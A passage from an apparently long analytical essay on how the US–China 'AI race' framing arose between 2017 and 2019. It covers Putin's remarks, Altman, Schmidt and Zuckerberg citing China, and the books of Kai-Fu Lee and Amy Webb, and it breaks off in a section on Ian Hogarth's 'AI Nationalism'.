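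The idea that leadership in AI brings geopolitical power also appeared in Congress without Putin's quotation. Representative Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, opened a House hearing on 14 February 2018 by calling dominance in AI "a guaranteed leg up in the realm of geopolitics and economics" (Hurd (2018), in *Chairman Will Hurd Opening Statement*). Hurd spoke of unnamed "allies and adversaries" and did not mention Putin. His claim was also much weaker than Putin's, which was that the leader in AI would rule the world.

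### Russia's position in AI

In its September 2017 report, Quartz described Russia as having "little presence in mainstream AI research". The signs of Russian activity it listed were a new private fund of $100 million to invest in start-ups worldwide, and company research on drones, robots and missiles that could choose their own targets. According to Russian state media, the armed forces were also developing cruise missiles that could analyse radar signals and set their own height, speed and direction (GantNews). So Russia was a serious participant in the military competition, but a minor one in the other competitions that people call the AI race.

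Putin returned to the subject on 30 May 2019 at School 21, a Moscow programming school that the state had set up with the bank Sberbank. He said that anyone who gained a monopoly in AI would obviously "rule the world" (TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*). He called the struggle for technological leadership "a field of global competition" and demanded "technological sovereignty" for Russia, for its economy as well as its defence.

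In 2017 Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, but in 2019 he said this of whoever held a monopoly. The second claim is much easier to defend, because a country can lead in AI while rivals a year behind have most of the same abilities, and it's hard to see how that lead would let it rule anyone. The 2019 wording also fits the warning that most people left out when they quoted the 2017 remark, which suggests that monopoly had been his concern all along. His offer to share had faded by 2019, although he still wanted Russia to attract scientists from around the world.

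Putin listed a modest set of Russian advantages: strong schools of mathematics and physics, good training for programmers, widespread mobile internet, and some world-class work in computer vision, voice recognition and cybersecurity. He also called for better protection of intellectual property. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) suggests this may have been a response to worries about talented developers emigrating.

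Russia's proposed spending was also modest. A deputy prime minister said that a federal AI project might cost about $1.3 billion over six years if the government approved it (TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019)). In the United States, a single Pentagon research agency, DARPA, had announced plans in September 2018 to invest more than $2 billion in AI.

Putin signed Russia's national AI strategy on 10 October 2019 (the Kremlin's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019)), more than two years after the lesson in Yaroslavl and China's plan. The strategy aimed to make Russia more technologically independent and place it "among world leaders", according to RUSSOFT's *President Putin signs national AI development strategy* (2019), a summary by a Russian software association. China's plan had aimed to lead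 the world by 2030. Putin later said that AI platforms were mostly foreign (HSE) and that "monopolistic dominance" of foreign AI in Russia was unacceptable (Associated Press).

### Why a Russian sentence served an argument about China

A writer in 2018 who wanted to argue that the United States was in a race it had to win needed a capable rival and a very large prize. China was the rival. Paul Scharre ranked it "second only to the United States" in AI at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in January 2018, published as *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019). But China's State Council had taken many pages to describe the prize, in terms of industrial output, productivity and security, while Putin described it in one memorable sentence. Together, the two sources suggested a rival with both the means and the ambition to dominate the world, although the evidence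 of means came from China and that of ambition from Russia.

The word "whoever" made the remark easy to quote, because readers could fill in any country they liked. It also helped that it came from an adversary of the United States, which made it sound like an admission. When an American general says that AI will decide who rules the world, listeners may suspect that he wants a larger budget.

American strategy had also begun to treat Russia and China as a pair. After the White House called both of them revisionist powers in December 2017, readers could easily take a statement by one as evidence about the other. Hurd and Kelly (2018) similarly group the two countries in *Rise of the Machines*, a paper that followed the House hearings on AI, though they don't quote Putin. They warn of "an authoritarian country, such as Russia or China" overtaking the United States. In that part of the paper,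 the only figures they give for a rival are for China's research spending in general, not AI: a rise of 200 percent between 2000 and 2015, and a forecast that China would pass the United States by the end of 2018.

There is a reasonable defence of quoting Putin. Leaders who believe that the winner in AI will dominate everyone else may act on that belief even if it is false, so a president's statement of it matters whether or not his own country can compete. But applying this defence to China requires evidence that China's leaders shared the belief, and a Russian president's remark is not evidence of that. The Chinese plan's passages on international competition were better evidence, though they show only that Beijing wanted to be ahead, not that it expected to rule the world.

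Writers still quote Putin's sentence in new contexts. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* presents it after a paragraph about interest in AI among global superpowers, "including the US and China in particular".

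## Executives and officials who cited China, 2017–2019

Between 2017 and 2019, American executives and officials who warned of a race with China usually also asked for money, lighter regulation, military cooperation or changes in research policy. There is fairly good evidence that one of them, OpenAI's Sam Altman, could not support what he said about China. The others could point to public evidence of Chinese ambitions, though it often didn't support their specific requests.

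| Who | Funding | Lighter regulation | Military cooperation | Research policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2017 | Billions of dollars for OpenAI | | | |
| Eric Schmidt, November 2017 | More money for basic research | No "premature" rules | A military AI institute; faster purchasing | A national strategy; visas for foreign scientists |
| Mark Zuckerberg, April 2018 | | Room to develop face recognition; no break-up of Facebook | | |
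| House subcommittee, September 2018 | Steady growth in federal research spending | Existing rules before new ones | | Open government data; prize contests |
| Executive order, February 2019 | | Fewer barriers to the use of AI | | Priority for AI in research budgets |
| Pentagon AI strategy, February 2019 | | | Partnerships with companies and universities | |
| Mark Esper, 2019 | | | Company work on military AI | |

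### Altman and the "AGI Manhattan Project"

The earliest of these cases became public only in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In 2017 Altman was looking for money for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, which he had co-founded. According to Kanchwala's (2026) retelling in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, he told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme on the scale of the American effort to build the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI urgently needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace.

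When officials asked for evidence, Altman answered, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. The officials looked into it and found no sign of such a programme. One of them told the magazine that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

It was up to Altman to support his claim, and later events count against it, though a secret programme could in principle have gone undetected. Transformer calls centralising computing power a necessary condition for a serious, large-scale state-led attempt at AGI, and the Chinese government has still made no concerted move to do so. China did release a plan in July 2017, but it was mostly industrial policy.

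Whether Altman believed the claim is harder to say. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up. The official's quoted words support only the narrower conclusion that Altman used the claim to sell something, which he could have done while sincerely passing on a rumour. Kanchwala adds that Altman stressed national competition to government officials, and the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to people worried about safety. He could have believed both messages while choosing which to emphasise for each audience.

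The same investigation describes what OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". In 2017, according to Landymore's summary, co-founder Greg Brockman considered playing powers such as China and Russia off against each other, perhaps through a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Page Hedley, the company's ethics adviser, had instead suggested an international body for cooperation on safety. Jack Clark, then policy director, called the plan a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each party's best move for itself leaves all of them worse off. He said every nation would need to fund OpenAI because it would be "kind of dangerous" not to. OpenAI dropped the plan months later, after some employees threatened to quit.

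This is the most direct evidence from the period that people at an AI company saw rivalry between governments as a possible source of income. It is weak evidence about Altman's beliefs, however, because the plan was reportedly Brockman's. Some of the investigation's sources also have competing interests. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation draws on memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and other staff, and that Sutskever and Amodei later left to found rival companies.

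Altman called the article "incendiary" in a statement a few days later. In the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he admits to many mistakes and to being conflict-averse but does not address what he told officials about China. OpenAI did not get its billions from Washington and turned to private investors instead, including Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019.

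### Schmidt's warning and its headlines

In November 2017, Eric Schmidt was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outsiders who advise the Pentagon. On 1 November he summarised China's plan at a conference on AI and security in Washington, saying that the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030 (transcript, CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017).

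Schmidt said he had read the plan, but he overstated its middle step. The State Council aimed to lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, not to be better overall. These were also targets, which governments often miss. When an audience member asked for his own forecast, Schmidt gave a milder one. He assumed the American lead would continue over the next five years while China caught up "extremely quickly" and might draw level by the end. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

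The headlines left out the milder forecast. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented Schmidt's paraphrase of a Chinese target as his own prediction. The Washington Examiner's *Google* attributed the plan to "China's military", although Schmidt had spoken of both commercial and military uses. *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says* (Garamone, 2017), a Pentagon news report, stressed the board's advice that the department needed to catch up.

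Schmidt complained that the United States had no national AI strategy and criticised President Trump's proposed budget for cutting research. He wanted the military to buy AI systems faster, fund open research at universities, and set up the equivalent of an AI institute, which his board had already recommended. He also wanted to let in more foreign scientists, including Iranians, and said frankly that he wanted them to work for Alphabet and Google.

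The immigration request shows that the idea of a race gives little guidance on policy by itself. Schmidt argued that competition with China was a reason to admit more foreign talent. Seven weeks later, the White House cited the same kind of competition as a reason to consider visa restrictions on foreign science students. Both responses can be right only if the restrictions apply to very few people.

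Schmidt compared the situation to the aftermath of Sputnik and the building of the interstate highways. Whether the motive was fear or leadership, he said, "I don't care how we get there." The remark suggests he cared more about the investment than about the reason people gave for it. It is also consistent with a sincere belief that the investment was overdue, since he pointed out that the highways were useful whether or not anyone needed them to move missiles.

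Schmidt was less willing to talk about an arms race. When a State Department official asked whether companies would accept limits on their technology to prevent one, he replied that Chinese progress concerned him but did not necessarily amount to an arms race, and that he worried about "premature regulation". He also doubted that export restrictions would work well, because knowledge of the underlying mathematics was widespread and AI had no equivalent of the fissile material in nuclear weapons. A commission he chaired later recommended tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

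Both answers suited a company that sold software around the world and did not want new rules. When another questioner asked about the relationship between technology companies and the military, Schmidt brought up his own conflict of interest. He said he could not suggest Alphabet products to the military and never would, and that he wasn't very worried because military purchasing worked so differently from the technology business. His answer covered direct sales pitches but not Alphabet's interest in the research money, visas and light regulation he had just asked for.

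### Zuckerberg before the Senate

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to two Senate committees on 10 April 2018 because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to the hearing record (U.S. Senate, 2019), Zuckerberg suggested clearer explanations of how companies use data, complete control for users over what they share, and "enabling innovation". He said companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but Americans still had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

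When Zuckerberg cited China, he was asking for lighter rules rather than none, since he accepted a consent rule in the same sentence. Transformer's description of the remark as an early attempt to head off regulation is therefore partly right. At the hearing, he used the phrase "arms race" for Facebook's struggle with Russian operators of fake accounts, not for competition with China. He gave that struggle as a reason to have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review.

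Later, Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether Zuckerberg could have started Facebook in China. According to Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*, Zuckerberg answered that some Chinese internet companies were very strong and called them a "real strategic and competitive threat" that American technology policy should consider.

An Associated Press photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg had left on the table at a Senate hearing. Under the question "Break up FB?", the answer was that American technology companies were a key national asset and that a break-up would help their Chinese rivals. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) described this as an answer he had ready in case senators raised a break-up. The notes show that he or his staff had chosen competition with China as a defence of Facebook's size before anyone at the hearing attacked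 it. Witnesses routinely prepare answers, however, and doing so does not make the argument a bad one.

China had three billion-dollar companies that specialised in face recognition, and the United States had none. Quartz attributed much of that gap to the Chinese government, which backed the companies and used their products for public surveillance. American consent rules were not the main cause, so relaxing them would probably have done little to close the gap.

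Zuckerberg had also treated China differently when he hoped to do business there. He had met President Xi Jinping and lectured in Mandarin, and Facebook had reportedly developed software that could censor posts by region. Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, later alleged in Senate testimony that the company had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship tools. If that is true, Facebook's leaders considered cooperation with Beijing acceptable while they hoped to enter the Chinese market. They could still have come to see Chinese companies as dangerous competitors, especially once it was clear Facebook would stay blocked.

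Zuckerberg was right on that narrower point. Quartz wrote at the time that most of China's internet giants had not expanded meaningfully abroad, but that this could soon change. Within about two years TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, was one of Facebook's main competitors. Despite the China argument, the Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2020 to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

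### The House white paper

In Congress, talk of a race supported a broader list of requests. Hurd and Kelly put more federal spending on research and development at the top of the recommendations in their subcommittee's September 2018 white paper. Companies made part of the case for it. A vice president of Nvidia testified that other governments were raising research funding aggressively while American government research was "relatively flat", and an Intel executive said federal funding was not keeping pace with the rest of the industrialised world. Both companies make chips that AI researchers buy, but anyone can check their claims about federal budgets.

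Hurd and Kelly presented a chart as proof of "China's rapidly growing investment in AI", but the chart showed general research spending. Even by that measure, the United States still led the world in 2015, with $497 billion.

Hurd and Kelly recommended that, before writing new rules, the government check whether existing ones covered a risk and agree on a standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products. They cited the hands-off policy towards the internet in the 1990s as a model. They also asked agencies to update privacy rules where necessary and to make sure that outsiders could inspect algorithms used for important decisions about people. Their paper covers domestic concerns, including bias and lost jobs, as well as their worries about China.

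Many of Hurd and Kelly's requests predated the argument about a race with China that they used to support them. They urged the Trump administration to build on the Obama White House's three AI reports of 2016, which had not relied on that argument. They also backed an open-data bill that the House had already passed, and it became law in January 2019. Their campaign for a national strategy took longer, and in 2020 they were still preparing a resolution to outline one, according to *1 Pager on National AI Strategy Resolution* (2020) by BPC Action, the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank.

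### The White House and the Pentagon in 2019

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on maintaining American leadership in AI, on 11 February 2019. He directed agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets and to make more government data and computing power available to researchers. He also directed the White House budget office to draft guidance for regulators, partly to reduce barriers to the use of AI. Trump did not name China in the order, referring only to strategic competitors and adversaries. He also provided no new money, although people had cited China to ask for research funding.

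The Pentagon was more direct in the public summary of its AI strategy, released the next day. It named China and Russia as countries investing heavily in military AI and warned that this could erode American advantages. It wanted to adopt AI faster by working with private companies, universities and allies.

Mark Esper, who became defense secretary in July 2019, called on the technology industry to work with the military on AI and warned of China's ambitions, Transformer reports. He had a practical reason to ask, because Google had already decided not to renew its Pentagon contract for Project Maven. The Pentagon's AI budget request later rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Transformer. This is poor evidence that Esper's appeals worked, because most of the growth came after he left office and the defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI were also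 pushing for it.

Analysts disagreed about how much AI would change combat. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2019 that a small number expected minimal effect, while most expected an effect somewhere between evolutionary and revolutionary. The February documents also did not satisfy everyone who wanted a strategy. In the Atlantic Council's *A Candle in the Dark*, published in December 2019, a former defense secretary wrote that a coherent strategy had "yet to materialize" and cited growing competition with China and Russia.

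### Interest and sincerity

Most of these people probably meant what they said. China's government had published a plan to lead the world in AI, and an American official who ignored it would have been negligent. Executives at Google and Facebook were unusually well placed to judge Chinese competitors. People who know a technology well tend to work in it and profit from it, so discounting everyone with an interest would exclude many of the best-informed witnesses. Transformer, which is highly critical of the race story, grants that some of the story's advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

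Schmidt is the best example among the executives. He based his warning on a public document, gave a forecast less alarming than his summary of it, and resisted the term "arms race" when a questioner suggested it. Someone who only wanted to frighten the government into spending money would probably have done none of this. He also asked for things that would benefit Alphabet, and he most likely believed that helping American AI companies would help the country.

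Altman, by contrast, relied on a secret programme that nobody could check, and he failed to produce evidence when officials asked for it. The only public evidence for this is one magazine's account, published nearly nine years after the events. It supports the conclusion that he made an alarming claim without adequate grounds while asking for money, but it doesn't establish that he knew the claim was false.

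Zuckerberg's notes show what the argument was for, but not whether he believed it. Evidence of this kind usually can't show much more. It is often more useful to ask whether the request would have helped if the claim about China were true. More research funding fairly clearly would have. Looser rules on face recognition mostly would not have helped, nor would a large payment to one laboratory to match a programme that nobody could find.

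In 2017–2019, citing China was not yet enough to get a request granted in Washington. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, later told Transformer that there you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but in this period Altman did not get the billions he sought, and the executive order came without new money. The requests that did best, such as a higher priority for AI research and faster military adoption, already had support inside the government.

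## Popular books on AI superpowers, 2018–2019

Two popular books brought the AI rivalry between the United States and China to general readers. In *AI Superpowers* (September 2018), Kai-Fu Lee argued that China would catch up with the United States because success in AI now depended on applying known methods to large amounts of data. In *The Big Nine* (March 2019), the American futurist Amy Webb described a future shaped by nine companies and two national systems. Lee's main premise proved wrong, because new research mattered a great deal after 2018, but Chinese companies did become strong in several areas he had picked. Webb's scenarios cover about 50 years, so it is too early to judge most of them.

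### Lee's case for China

Lee's first premise is that AI has moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. The discovery was deep learning, in which a program built from many layers of simple units learns patterns from huge numbers of examples. *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018), an essay adapted from the book, calls deep learning the field's only true breakthrough in 60 years and compares the period that followed to the one in which people learned to use electricity for light, cooking and trains. If no other breakthrough is close, a country gains more from engineers who apply deep learning to banking or transport than from a few brilliant scientists.

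Lee's second premise, which the Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review* (2020) pairs with the first, is that AI has moved from relying on expertise to relying on data. He argued that once everyone knows the algorithms, whoever has the most data builds the best product. In the book, he wrote that if data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia. He estimated the size of China's advantage in an October 2018 talk, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* (2018). He said Chinese companies had three to four times as many users as American ones, and three to four times as much information about each user, because people in China paid for meals, bicycles and even taxes by phone. He multiplied the two to get a tenfold advantage.

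According to the study guide SuperSummary, Lee thinks a country needs four inputs: data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive government.

Lee calls China's entrepreneurs gladiators. In his account, years of copying, dirty tricks and very long working hours eliminated weak companies and left founders who were extremely good at finding out what users wanted. These founders also "went heavy", managing delivery riders and shared bicycles themselves instead of only writing the app, which let them collect more data.

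He concedes that America has the best scientists. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that America had ten times as many of the thousand or so "super experts" as China, while China had more of the next hundred thousand and many more of the next million. China was therefore "fully equipped with engineers to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI".

Lee described government support less dramatically than many American accounts did. As far as he knew, the State Council had attached no funding to its 2017 AI plan. He thought the plan mattered because it set a tone, and local governments and companies then experimented on their own. One province built a highway with sensors that communicate with cars, and banks that read the plan became more willing to buy AI software.

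### The four waves and their scores

Lee divides AI applications into four waves, all under way at once. For each wave, he scores the balance between the two countries in 2018 and predicts it for five years later. The table gives the American share first.

| Wave | What it does | US–China, 2018 | US–China, 2023 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Learns from clicks to choose adverts, news and videos | 50–50 | 40–60 |
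| Business AI | Learns from company records, for example to predict which loans will fail | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI | Recognises faces, speech and objects through cameras and microphones | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous AI | Moves and handles things, as in driverless cars and fruit-picking robots | 90–10 | 50–50 |

With equal weights, the average moves from about 68–32 in America's favour to 45–55 against it. Many readers took roughly this message from the book, though Lee gives no reason to weight the waves equally, and the scores are his own judgement. Preston McAfee, a former chief economist of Microsoft, strongly recommended the book, but in *Review of AI Superpowers* he found it ironic that an author so keen on data should make "a series of forecasts with no data whatsoever behind them".

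The table also has no row for a program that can do many kinds of task. Lee thought of AI as a set of tools, each trained for one job, and he thought there was no known engineering path to anything more general.

### Arms races and jobs

Lee did not want readers to think of AI as an arms race. Near the end of the book, he acknowledges that "superpowers" in his title recalls the Cold War, but says he means technological capability, not a contest for military supremacy. He also warns that because a race has only one winner, people who talk about an AI race will assume that China's gain must be America's loss. *I recommend AI Superpowers*, a notice in the Duke University law journal *Judicature*, reports that he urges readers to see AI as a chance to work together.

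Lee warned against race talk because he saw the American and Chinese internet markets as "parallel universes". When a Chinese investor funds a Chinese company that sells to Chinese customers, he reasoned, no American company loses anything. This argument is good for food delivery apps but weaker for products that companies export, and Lee sometimes argued the other way. In IEEE Spectrum's interview *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he made a race argument against caution, saying that if the United States slowed down driverless trucks to protect drivers' jobs, China would catch up, perfect the technology and export it to the rest of the world, and American drivers would lose their jobs anyway.

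Lee worried more about jobs than about who would win. He writes that as he watched AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, he was frightened of mass unemployment, not killer robots. He told IEEE Spectrum that about half the world's jobs were in danger, though he wasn't sure whether they would disappear in 15 years or 30. Earlier technologies took a century or more to spread, which gave people time to invent new kinds of work, but he thought AI would allow only a generation. He didn't think cash payments would solve the problem, because people also get a sense of purpose from their jobs.

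His answer is to create many more jobs that depend on human warmth, an idea he connects to his own cancer treatment. In his example, an AI system diagnoses a patient, and a caregiver with four years of training explains the result and listens. McAfee doubted the premise, arguing that AI that works well only on narrow tasks is more likely to help skilled workers than to replace them, much as a bulldozer needs a more skilled operator than a shovel does.

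IEEE Spectrum called Lee's book "something of a bait and switch" because the first half describes a battle for dominance and Lee then tells readers not to waste time worrying about who will win. Much of the publicity covered only the first half. Chandler's *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018) began with a forecast that China would overtake the United States within a decade. After Lee spoke at New York University, its engineering school, NYU Tandon, posted *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, with a headline that put a possible Chinese victory as little as two years away.

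### Lee's stake in the forecast

Lee was well placed to compare the two countries, having worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google before founding his fund, Sinovation Ventures. He also stood to gain if people believed him. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the fund invested "basically" only in China, that AI was its biggest area, and that the companies it backed "sold a lot more" after the State Council's plan came out. The Wire China reported in a January 2025 profile that the fund managed $3 billion and that many of its investors were Chinese government bodies. One of them, the Xiamen city finance bureau, invested about $68 million.

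He said his firm stayed away from weapons. But in 2013 it had invested in Megvii, a face recognition company that the US government later sanctioned over the surveillance of Uyghurs. Megvii denied the accusation.

This is a reason to look for other support for his claims about Chinese companies, especially where he offers anecdotes. It doesn't make his forecasts wrong, and he included some points that an investor in China might have preferred to leave out, such as the American lead in top researchers.

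### Readers in Washington

*AI Superpowers* reached number six on the New York Times bestseller list, and US senators read advance copies, according to The Wire China. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, praised it on the cover. Anthony Kennedy, a Supreme Court justice until July 2018, recommended it to the reviewer who wrote *Finding Humanity in the Great Power Competition for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Senator Mark Warner, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it the best book he had read that year. His comment, which appears in AI4K12's *AI Super Powers*, mentioned the economic upheaval that AI would cause, a subject of the book's second half, but not China.

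This is good evidence that powerful people read the book, but much weaker evidence that it changed any policy. By September 2018, Congress had already created its AI commission and the Pentagon had named China as a main rival. The book more likely gave people who already held this view facts and a convenient word.

Magazines and broadcasters used stronger language than Lee did. In October 2018, WIRED published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", by its editor, Nicholas Thompson, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer. They feared that AI would strengthen authoritarian governments, and that the United States and China would both lose if they cut themselves off from each other. They were arguing against a cold war, but their title implied that one had already begun. A year later, the American public broadcaster PBS advertised a documentary by saying that AI had been called "The New Space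 Race" (Frontline (2019)). A review in the Guardian, which the publisher quotes in AI Superpowers' *About the Book*, repeated Lee's warning that humanity would lose in an escalating arms race, no matter who won.

### Webb's nine companies and three scenarios

In *The Big Nine*, Amy Webb, who teaches at New York University, divides nine companies into the "G-MAFIA" (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple) and the "BAT" (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent). In her view, according to Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence*, the American companies answer to the market and the Chinese ones serve their government. Webb's list adds IBM and Apple to the seven dominant companies Lee had named.

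She then describes three ways the next 50 years might go. A Washington University reading group, ProSPER, gives the details:

- **Optimistic:** The United States adopts a national AI strategy, its companies make their systems work together, and democracies form a global alliance on AI. China's economy falters, and China gives up its authoritarian programme in order to join.
- **Pragmatic:** American companies compete for government money and put speed before safety. China becomes economically independent of the West, hacks Western devices and "digitally" conquers the United States.
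- **Catastrophic:** American companies build their own system for scoring citizens, and China becomes the leading AI power. It eventually uses medical nanorobots inside people's bodies to exterminate the population of the United States and its allies.

In a 2019 HuffPost interview, *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?*, Webb said "optimistic" meant only that people had made the best decisions available to them. She thought the other two scenarios were much more likely, and that the catastrophic one was "more and more plausible" unless countries found a better way to work with China. She blamed the United States for antagonising China.

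Webb's main recommendations were for the American government and companies. According to the book blog Mal Warwick on Books, she wanted a national strategy with a budget of tens of billions of dollars. She opposed most new regulation, arguing that a company such as Google could not work under a dozen different sets of rules. She preferred economic incentives for companies to plan ahead and be open about their use of data. Eric Schmidt had asked for something similar in 2017, though Webb, unlike him, had no company's interests to protect.

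The reading group at Washington University objected, fairly, that all three scenarios amounted to a cold war between two countries. Webb asks for cooperation with China, but in her best future China cooperates only after its economy fails, and in the others China wins. Her argument relies more on the race frame than Lee's does, though his book has the more warlike title. The group also noticed that in the optimistic scenario Webb suggests American universities could pressure Beijing by banning Chinese students, and that no country from the global South helps lead her alliance. HuffPost's interviewer pointed out that the two systems were less separate than Webb implied, since Apple had agreed to store its Chinese customers' data with a state-owned company.

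*The Big Nine* had a more mixed reception. In *Amy Webb's The Big Nine predicts the impact of AI*, VentureBeat's reviewer liked the book's use of scenarios but thought it did little to explain how each company might change work, government or health care.

### Does China have a data advantage?

Jeffrey Ding, the Oxford researcher who had studied China's AI plan, made the most useful early criticism of Lee's data argument. He and two colleagues also reviewed the book in *Foreign Affairs*. In June 2019, he testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Vanian (2019) interviewed him a month later for *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*.

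Ding complained that people described China's strengths without checking whether other countries had them too. For example, writers often mentioned that China had a database of over a billion facial images, but rarely that the FBI had one of over 640 million. (The FBI figure is about twice the population of the United States, so it must count pictures, not people.) Similarly, he pointed out that Chinese patents and papers were numerous, but that researchers outside China cited them less often than American ones. He also doubted estimates of China's AI workforce, because there was no standard for who counted and some workers had only technical certificates.

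Ding also rejected the idea that people in China don't care about privacy and that companies there could therefore collect whatever data they liked. He said that privacy from the government was weak in China, but that Chinese consumers did want privacy from companies. Lee partly agreed, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese consumers were starting to ask for privacy and that selling personal data was already a crime.

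McAfee disputed the value of the data itself. He argued that records of what people search for or buy go out of date quickly, while a labelled photograph of a bridge stays useful for decades. For a task like recognising photographs, a company may already have as much data as it needs. Payment records in China were also available only to two companies, Alipay and WeChat Pay, and Visa handled a similar volume. His best point, which uses Lee's own reasoning, is that if the Chinese market is so unusual that only Chinese companies can succeed there, data from it won't help much anywhere else.

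Another problem with Lee's tenfold figure is that it compares companies that serve only their home markets. Lee conceded to IEEE Spectrum that Google probably had more users than Tencent because Google is international, but argued that detailed data on people with the same language and habits is worth more than thin data from many countries. That may be true for choosing adverts, but it is no reason to expect a tenfold advantage in AI generally.

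The data argument remains popular in Washington. In April 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held a hearing on China's "expanding strategy for data dominance", published as *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026).

### The forecasts against the record to 2026

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that his argument assumed no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, and that this assumption "may very well be wrong". If there were another breakthrough, he said, the United States would probably lead. This caveat proved more accurate than his main forecast. In June 2017, more than a year before the book came out, researchers mostly from Google had published the transformer, a design for neural networks that made it practical to train them on far more text. OpenAI used the design to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

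The companies that pulled ahead relied on elite researchers, text from the public internet and enormous computing power, and had little use for records of daily life in Chinese cities. A defender of Lee could reply, with some reason, that the transformer is still deep learning and that training ever larger models is implementation on a grand scale. But computing power isn't among Lee's four inputs, and it became the input that the US government tried hardest to deny to China, through export controls on advanced chips. Lee felt the effect himself after he founded an AI company, 01.AI, in Beijing in 2023. He said that having to make do with Chinese chips was "not fun".

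The Wire China's January 2025 profile called Lee's prediction a "flub" and described China's performance in generative AI as underwhelming. Days later, DeepSeek released R1. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Lee was wrong about who would lead and why, but he was closer to the truth about the size of the gap than the people who dismissed him in early 2025.

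Lee's and Webb's lists of companies are both outdated. Neither includes OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist yet, but OpenAI had been operating since 2015. Lee and Webb both expected the companies that already had the most users to stay ahead.

There is no agreed way to assess Lee's scores for the four waves, though some seem to point in the right direction. In his review, McAfee questioned the strength of Chinese internet companies because most were not flourishing abroad. TikTok, Temu and Shein have since done so, which supports Lee on internet AI. Both countries had driverless taxis carrying passengers by 2023, which fits Lee's forecast of a draw, but human drivers still did almost all the work. According to VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*, Lee now expects China to lead in consumer apps and robotics, and the United States to keep its lead in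 business use and advanced research. This is a more modest claim than the one that made him famous. The period covered by his jobs forecast does not end until at least 2033.

American officials have come to use Lee's term "AI superpower" for their own country. In clips that open Brookings' podcast episode *The Beijing Brief* (June 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the United States "an AI superpower", with China second and "trailing substantially". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum then makes the comparison that Lee had tried to discourage: "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

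## Ian Hogarth's forecast of AI nationalism

Kai-Fu Lee and Amy Webb wrote mainly about the United States and China, but the British technology investor Ian Hogarth also considered what other governments would do. In *AI Nationalism*, an essay he posted on his website on 13 June 2018, he predicted that states would increasingly protect and control their own AI companies, much as they had come to control nuclear technology and oil. Much of this has happened, but Hogarth was wrong about American antitrust policy and did not foresee US export controls on chips.

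### Why governments would act

Hogarth described three ways in which machine learning could upset the balance between countries. Commercial AI would create huge businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested best might end up with the strongest economy. AI would also change warfare, through cyberattacks and weapons such as Lockheed Martin's partly autonomous Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. Finally, more general AI would speed up science. Hogarth thought this might matter most, and gave the example of a country whose lead in AI lets it build the first practical fusion reactor.

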